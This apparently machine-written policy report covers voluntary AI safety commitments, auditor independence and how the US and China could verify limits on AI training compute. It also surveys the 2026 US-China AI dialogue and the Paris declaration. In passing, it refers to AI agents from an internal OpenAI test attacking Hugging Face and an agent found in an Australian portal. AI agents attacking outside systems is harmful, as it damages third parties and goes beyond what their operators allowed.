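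Critics of voluntary commitments can argue that companies have weak incentives to keep them. A company that pauses bears all the losses, while much of the benefit goes to outsiders such as Hugging Face or Australian patients. If one signatory drops its controls to release a model sooner, the others lose business by keeping theirs, and the accord has no penalty to offset that advantage. The pauses of July and August also followed an embarrassing attack, so they are weaker evidence of how a company would respond to a warning unknown to outsiders. In June, OpenAI let a run continue despite such a warning.

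A voluntary promise is better than none if outsiders can check whether the company keeps it. Without a law, anything the accord might achieve therefore depends heavily on the external auditors.

### Who pays the auditor?

In *Schellman CEO*, Avani Desai (2026) objects that the accord does not define who is qualified to audit an AI company, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could both claim to comply, one after a thorough examination and the other after a friendly one with a narrow scope. An auditor might also assess controls it had helped design. Desai wants auditors to disclose their business ties, explain their methods, state what they left out and submit to review by others.

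Desai is the chief executive of Schellman, a firm that sells accredited audits of this kind, so stricter requirements could bring it customers and keep out competitors. Her description of the gap is easy to check against the accord, so her financial interest is more of a reason for caution about her preferred remedy, accreditation, which established firms already have.

*AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (Stout, 2026) makes a more basic objection. It was written before the accord and discusses proposals for licensed private bodies that would verify AI systems against goals set by the government. The companies being assessed would pay these verifiers, much as bond issuers pay the agencies that rate them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, rating agencies gave high ratings to many mortgage investments that later collapsed. Stout also argues that verifiers could do their work only if they had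 the power to demand information and withdraw certificates, and that this power would have to come from the state.

An auditor chosen and paid by the company it audits can profit from keeping quiet about faults. Suppose it expects to earn 20 million dollars from a client over the coming years and would lose the contract if it reported a serious fault. If it kept quiet and the fault later became public, the damage to its reputation would cost it 100 million dollars. An auditor that cared only about money would keep quiet unless the chance of exposure were above 20 per cent. If someone other than the client chose the auditor and guaranteed its fee, reporting the fault would cost it nothing, so even a small chance of exposure would give it a financial reason to report.

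One argument for paid auditors is that companies also pay their financial auditors, and investors still find the accounts useful. Professional standards, liability and the risk of losing other clients all discourage false reports. Governments would also struggle to hire enough people who understand the newest models. But financial auditors work under detailed rules and are inspected by regulators, and the accord has no such rules or regulators. Stout prefers clear, enforceable rules against particular misuses to general audits. Such rules would be simpler, but a rule against hacking did not help Australia notice the agent in its portal.

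METR's investigation shows that an unpaid reviewer can also depend on a company. METR took no fee from OpenAI but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about 400,000 dollars, for the analysis. OpenAI chose the period under investigation, agreed the seven questions and could remove non-public information from the published report. The questions covered what the agents did and why, but not how well the safeguards had worked or how OpenAI had handled the incident, so nobody outside the company examined why its staff let the June run continue. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, also pointed out what OpenAI had still not disclosed.

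METR got a lot in return. When its early drafts noted gaps in the data, OpenAI invited the team back twice and gave it a much fuller set of transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning. The published report includes findings that are unflattering to OpenAI, and METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to its conclusions. A reviewer with a legal right of entry but no help from the engineers might have learned less in six days.

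METR says in a footnote that it knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. It stands by its conclusions. An investigator that the company could not refuse would not have to consider whether its findings would affect future invitations.

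## Could countries verify limits on AI?

METR could examine OpenAI's records because OpenAI invited it. No agreement gives the American or Chinese government a right to examine the other country's AI laboratories. If the two countries wanted to limit AI, each would need a way to tell whether the other was keeping its word.

Many proposals start with compute, the computing power used to train or run an AI model, measured in operations or chip use. Training the largest models takes thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks or months, which is hard to do unnoticed. In *Proving the Negative*, which draws on the test ban talks, Daley uses the example of an agreement under which the United States and China must each declare any training run above a certain number of operations before it starts, and allow monitoring of it. The agreement would give each country warning of what the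 other was about to build, but wouldn't stop either from training anything.

Stricter proposals need the same information. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want a coalition led by the United States and China to restrict both dangerous research and the scale of training itself.

To put invented numbers on Daley's example, suppose the threshold is 10²⁶ operations and each chip performs 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A run at the threshold then takes about 56 million chip-hours, or about 25,700 chips working for 90 days.

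| Step | Who would do it |
|---|---|
| Rule | The two governments set the threshold, and national laws bind laboratories, cloud providers and owners of large computing clusters |
| Observation | Those companies keep records of chip use that are hard to alter unnoticed |
| Interpretation | A jointly run technical secretariat compares the records with chip inventories and other evidence |
| Attribution | The secretariat asks for access to a suspicious site and finds out who ran the job |
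| Decision | The governments apply a definition of a serious breach that they agreed beforehand |
| Response | Closer inspection first, then suspension of access to each other's markets |

### What could outsiders see?

A run of this size would be easier to spot than a secret enrichment plant. If each chip needs about 1 kilowatt, including cooling, 25,700 of them need about 26 megawatts. That is more than 250 times Miller's estimate for a centrifuge plant making a bomb's worth of uranium a year. Satellites can photograph the building, its cooling equipment and its power lines.

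Electricity records can also test what an owner declares. If a site reports 100,000 chips but uses enough power for 150,000, the owner would need to explain the difference. The records are less useful for determining what the chips are doing. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think it would be difficult to recognise training from power use if a determined government tried to disguise it, though easier if inspectors had temporary access to the code.

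They would therefore rather track chips than search for hidden data centres, because only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, and a country could split a training run among many small sites that are hard to find. Inspectors would count the chips once, in data centres or as they left the factory, and then use cameras to check that none had moved. Nuclear inspectors use seals and cameras in the same way.

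The first count of chips would be the hardest, because American export records would help only with American chips and China is developing its own. The most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese companies may buy is the H200, and they had ordered few by November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A complete inventory would have to include Chinese chip factories, as well as chips in other countries, since companies can rent those over the internet.

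A chip could also report roughly where it is. A server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key stored inside the chip and sends it back. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means the reply came from within 1,000 kilometres. Several servers can narrow the area further. But someone who extracted the key could use it to reply from one country while the chip worked in another, so the method needs chips that resist tampering.

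### From records to proof

Knowing where the chips are doesn't show whether they are training a model above the threshold. To check that, the secretariat would need a record of each job, including which chips ran it, for how long and with what program. To make later changes detectable, the operator could send the secretariat a cryptographic fingerprint of each record as soon as the record was made. The fingerprint is a short number calculated from the record, and changing even one character would give a different number.

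A fingerprint can't show that the record was true to begin with. Volkswagen, for example, could have sent regulators fingerprints of unaltered but misleading test results. The secretariat could check a record by running part of the declared job again and comparing the result with a saved copy of the chips' memory. Because this check would expose the program, Scher and Thiergart say it would have to happen in a data centre that both sides trusted not to leak the program, which they call "a tall order".

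Another method makes forbidden training impractical instead of recording it. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange corrections to its numbers, while chips that answer users' questions send out little more than text. Inspectors could therefore allow fast connections within a group of, say, 128 chips but only slow ones to the outside. If a model has a trillion numbers and each correction takes two bytes, sending one full set over a link of 10 megabytes a second would take more than two days, and training needs many thousands of such exchanges. A written answer would pass in a fraction of a second. Better compression would weaken this limit, but Scher and Thiergart consider the method especially promising because it needs only small changes to existing equipment and no access to anyone's code.

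Whatever mix of methods it used, an operator would try to show that it had too few unexplained chip-hours for an undeclared run. How hard this is depends on how many sites a cheater can combine. Suppose each data centre has 100,000 chips and the secretariat checks randomly chosen records with a method that always detects a false one.

| | One data centre | Ten data centres working together |
|---|---|---|
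| Chip-hours available in 90 days | 216 million | 2,160 million |
| Share needed for an undeclared run | 26% | 2.6% |
| Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding a false record | About 10 | About 115 |

If an operator could account for 90 per cent of a single data centre's chip-hours, that would be enough to rule out an undeclared run there. But if ten data centres each left 10 per cent unexplained, the missing chip-hours would together be enough for almost four undeclared runs. Making 115 checks would still be manageable, though persuading a government to allow them would be harder.

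Monitoring must also be fast enough to warn a government before a training run finishes. If one data centre used all its 100,000 chips, the run would take 23 days. A quarterly report could arrive two months after it ended. With weekly reports, five days of analysis and ten days to arrange a visit, inspectors would arrive on day 22, leaving the government one day to stop the run. Unlike plutonium, a finished model can be copied, and its owner can store the copies on other computers.

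### How much of this exists?

Few of these methods are ready for use between rival governments. The assessments below come mainly from Scher and Thiergart and may now be too pessimistic about some newer equipment.

| Method | State |
|---|---|
| Satellite images, electricity records | Exist |
| Inspectors who count chips and install cameras | Could start at once if governments allowed it |
| Interviews and protection for whistleblowers | Exist, with long precedent in other fields |
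| Chips that run approved code without revealing the data | On sale, but perhaps not secure against a state |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | Needs small changes to existing equipment |
| Ways to measure and reduce what a check gives away | Shown to work in six limited tasks, according to Daley |
| Reliable location reports from chips | Proposed; needs better protection against tampering |
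| A tamper-resistant processor that supervises each AI chip | Proposed; one version might take under two years to design and test |
| A data centre that both countries trust | Proposed |

Most plans also leave out some more ordinary equipment. amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* lists power monitors, devices that copy network traffic for inspection, and a way to prove that data has been securely erased. It recommends using them alongside intelligence, whistleblowers and audits.

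Scher and Thiergart nevertheless think countries could verify many AI agreements even if they needed to do so very soon, because physical access can often substitute for missing technology. For example, if countries lack the technology to verify a chip's location remotely, an inspector can check it in person.

Harack, Trager and colleagues are less optimistic about the present. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, July 2025), they judge that rules for computing in data centres, which would include the declaration agreement, cannot be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort. They mainly propose that data centres install equipment built only for verification, and that the two sides set up a shared data centre to check sensitive records without revealing them.

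The two studies differ less on the technology than on what governments will tolerate. Harack and colleagues deliberately make four worst-case assumptions: companies can train large models across scattered sites with little loss of efficiency, better methods quickly reduce the compute needed for a given ability, armies and spies use AI for secret work, and a treaty may have to cover that work. Under those assumptions, in-person inspection is a security risk. If Washington and Beijing were frightened enough to accept inspectors anyway, Scher and Thiergart's view would be the better guide. Otherwise, the secretariat would have to wait for equipment that reveals less to inspectors.

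Chinese and Western researchers have begun to work on this together. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published by the Safe AI Forum on 24 November, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) describe how to turn a broad goal into specific, checkable claims. It might be possible to verify that "these chips ran no undeclared job above 10²⁶ operations in March", but not that "we train AI responsibly". They discuss approaches based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, which they regard as complementary. They say that the methods differ in maturity, and that finding arrangements both countries could accept will take more research, testing and discussion with the authorities and companies concerned.

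### Who would judge and punish a breach?

Panda and McKeon warn that people who borrow from nuclear verification often confuse two tasks. The IAEA checks whether a state's civilian nuclear programme is really civilian. Arms control verification lets the parties to an agreement judge each other's behaviour. The declaration agreement would need both. Each government would have to make its companies keep honest records, and the secretariat would have to judge whether the government was cheating. The second task is harder, because a government that orders a secret run can also order its regulator to overlook it.

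They add that definitions and mechanics are tedious but critical. In the example, the negotiators would have to define a training run. A company might stop at 90 per cent of the threshold, give the model a new name and continue the next week. Or it might train two models at 60 per cent each and combine them. A definition that counted every later adjustment to a model would cover both cases, but might also require companies to declare routine updates.

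Joint control of the secretariat could also let either government block a finding, as permanent members can block resolutions in the Security Council. The secretariat could avoid this by reporting measurements and leaving each government to draw its own conclusion, roughly as the test ban network does. Both governments would then have better evidence, but no agreed verdict.

The response to violations is the least developed part of the plan. If China caught the United States making an undeclared training run, its obvious response would be to stop declaring its own. That would only return both countries to where they would be without the agreement, and Iklé showed in 1961 why that prospect doesn't deter cheating. Daley proposes closer inspection and loss of market access, which would leave the violator worse off. But some of the most relevant trade has already stopped. The United States already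 withholds its best chips from China, and Chinese companies buy few H200s, so Washington can't easily deter Beijing by threatening to cut off either.

### How good verification can make agreement harder

Daley mainly argues that three familiar problems could make one another worse. The first, described by Coe and Vaynman, is that inspections that reassure one side may expose the other. To confirm that a run stayed below the threshold, the secretariat might want to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how busy they are. The same information shows how quickly a country could mobilise its computers in a crisis and where its bottlenecks are.

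Suppose China agrees to release only a weekly statement that no undeclared run has crossed the threshold. American analysts have less information and can't exclude a run spread over several military sites. Someone has to decide how much doubt is acceptable, as in 1963, when the choice between three and seven inspections didn't follow from seismology. American politicians who dislike the agreement can describe every possible trick as proof that nobody can verify it. The American government then demands more access to satisfy them, which increases China's original fear of spying.

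AI speeds this up, because software that can find a secret training run in chip records can also work out a laboratory's schedule from them, especially when combined with satellite images, job advertisements and research papers. Governments also have to consider what better software might extract from the stored data in ten years. This is why Daley thinks a technically stronger monitor can make agreement harder to reach.

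He suggests two ways to slow the process. The first is what he calls filterability, meaning that the inspected country can check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on, instead of relying on their promise to ignore the rest. Engineers would also have to test what repeated answers reveal when combined. The second is to have a trusted panel test the possible tricks under agreed assumptions, before the final stage of negotiations, and publish how likely each one is to work. Opponents of the agreement could still object, but they would have to address the measured risk.

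The argument rests on analogy, since there is no AI agreement to test it on, and the process he describes is not inevitable. The negotiators of the INF Treaty escaped a similar process by narrowing the inspections until both sides could agree to them. A government can also accept doubt. This is close to Panda and McKeon's first lesson, that good verification means avoiding worst-case planning. They acknowledge how hard this is for governments, since the more harm a technology could do, the harder it is to set aside the worst case.

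Another of their lessons is to do the technical work before the politics look promising. As Daley notes, the scientists who designed much of the test ban network spent two decades on it. They also had an arms control system to build on. He thinks AI would need much shorter cycles, perhaps starting with unofficial exercises in which companies and laboratories learn what a verification method detects and what confidential information it reveals. Panda and McKeon propose an exchange between verification experts.

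### Where AI is least like uranium

The comparison with nuclear weapons is more useful for understanding how inspections would work than for understanding what inspectors would look for or why the two countries would let them in.

#### The same chips do everything

AI chips leave no trace comparable to the dust that reveals secret uranium enrichment. The same cluster can serve customers, analyse intelligence for an army and train a new model, and its operators can switch between these tasks by loading different software. Daley places AI data centres between missile silos and biotechnology. A data centre is as visible as a silo, which is large, fixed and built for one purpose, but its use is almost as hard to identify as that of a fermenter, which may make beer, vaccines or a weapon.

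Verification may still be possible, because the agreement would require every large run to be declared, whatever its purpose, and inspectors would only have to measure its size. But they would have to measure it in places where the owner has good reasons, unrelated to cheating, to keep them out.

#### The significant quantity keeps shrinking

The IAEA can plan its work around 8 kilograms of plutonium because the physics of a bomb doesn't change. Compute is a less stable measure, since researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. Suppose the number of operations needed halves every year. After three years, a model that once took 10²⁶ operations would take an eighth as many, and 3,200 chips could train it in 90 days.

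A fixed threshold would then give no warning of such a model. If the negotiators lowered it to an eighth, a cheater with ten data centres would need only 0.32 per cent of those centres' chip-hours, and the secretariat would have to check about 930 records instead of 115. Far more companies would also have to declare their runs.

Models can also gain abilities without a new training run above the threshold, by using more compute for each answer. Daley concludes that monitoring training compute makes sense for now but not permanently. The agreement would need a procedure for revising the threshold, and an opponent could try to block each revision.

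#### The leader may not want a warning system

Some nuclear agreements worked partly because each side knew it could not escape the other's weapons, so neither gained much from a small lead. Daley accepts that AI could be different. If the first country to build a sufficiently advanced model got an advantage that its rival could never overcome, that country would have little reason to warn its rival.

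Under the deterrence condition, if the penalty stays at 4 but the gain from cheating rises from 1 to 20, the chance of detection and punishment needed to deter cheating rises from 20 to 83 per cent. With a gain of 100, the required chance is 96 per cent. The winner of an AI race might also be strong enough to ignore the penalty, and then even certain detection would not deter it.

But nobody knows whether a lead in AI would last. Daley's case for the agreement depends on that uncertainty, since a government that can't be sure of staying ahead has reason to value warning of what its rival is doing. American officials have given little sign of thinking this way. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said in November that keeping the technological lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. A government can believe that and still want to hear about accidents, which may be why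 the two countries have started with incidents rather than training runs.

### The US–China dialogue

China announced AI talks as a formal result of the May 2026 summit in Beijing, but the United States at first issued no matching statement, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that the two countries' trade teams discussed AI in September. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington later that month, both governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

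The official texts differ slightly on when the next exchange would take place. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House as saying "by November 2026" and the Chinese State Council as saying "in November 2026". On 10 November Bessent said the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

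It is unclear whether the promised exchange took place. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety and for AI to remain under human control. The governments may count that meeting as the exchange. English-language coverage of the summit does not clearly show that a separate session of the dialogue occurred. China's commerce ministry did announce that the countries' new Board of Trade had first met on 13 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

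The incident channel is equally hard to assess. On 10 November Bessent still described it as something the two sides had agreed to establish, and it is unclear whether it was working by December. The September announcement of the channel also did not define an incident or set a deadline for reporting one. The 1986 nuclear notification convention was weak on enforcement, but it did specify what a government had to report and to whom.

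Bessent also said the two sides agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in major military decisions made with AI. The agreement doesn't appear in any written statement released after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Harack and colleagues rate rules for AI-enabled weapons as barely verifiable today and expect only limited improvement after five years of work.

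The Washington think tank IFP recommends that the American government use the dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid AI progress and prepare verification measures. It cites a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked for the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination.

### The Paris declaration

The other November agreement is broader but leaves out the two countries that matter most for the example. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists the leaders of nine countries who signed it on 9 November: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Nine companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports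 that the American and Chinese governments had not signed, nor had Google or Meta.

The developers promise to disclose what their models can do and what risks they know of, and to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". They also commit to being able to shut down models under their control, even during training and internal use. This addresses a gap in Europe's rules for products on the market, which didn't fully cover the internal test whose agents attacked Hugging Face. The governments promise safe channels for whistleblowers, one of the few verification methods that already exist.

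The wording on incidents is more cautious. The signatories recognise the value of better reporting and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The text lists verification among its priorities, but it sets no compute threshold and creates no inspectorate. The signatories do commit to following safety standards under the oversight of national authorities, so the promises could gain some force in countries where regulators already have legal power over AI companies.

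Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, did not object to the content of the AI safety declaration that Canada joined. But he told Global News that without regulators to follow it up, "it will never work" (*Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*). CeSIA, a French AI safety group, made the same complaint, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

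| Arrangement | Verification | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue | None announced | None announced |
| US–China incident channel | None announced | None announced |
| Understanding on military AI | None explained | None explained |
| Paris declaration | Independent evaluation where the developer and the risk make it appropriate | None of its own; depends on national law |

None of these arrangements requires the United States or China to declare a training run. Their rivalry over chips was also growing. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips in other countries, and Beijing objected. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts saw these restrictions, an unfinished tariff deal and political change in Washington as tests of the two countries' improved relations.

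Export restrictions on advanced chips could make verification easier, because if fewer countries have the chips, fewer governments need to join an inventory of them. But the restrictions also give China a reason to build chips that no foreigner has counted.
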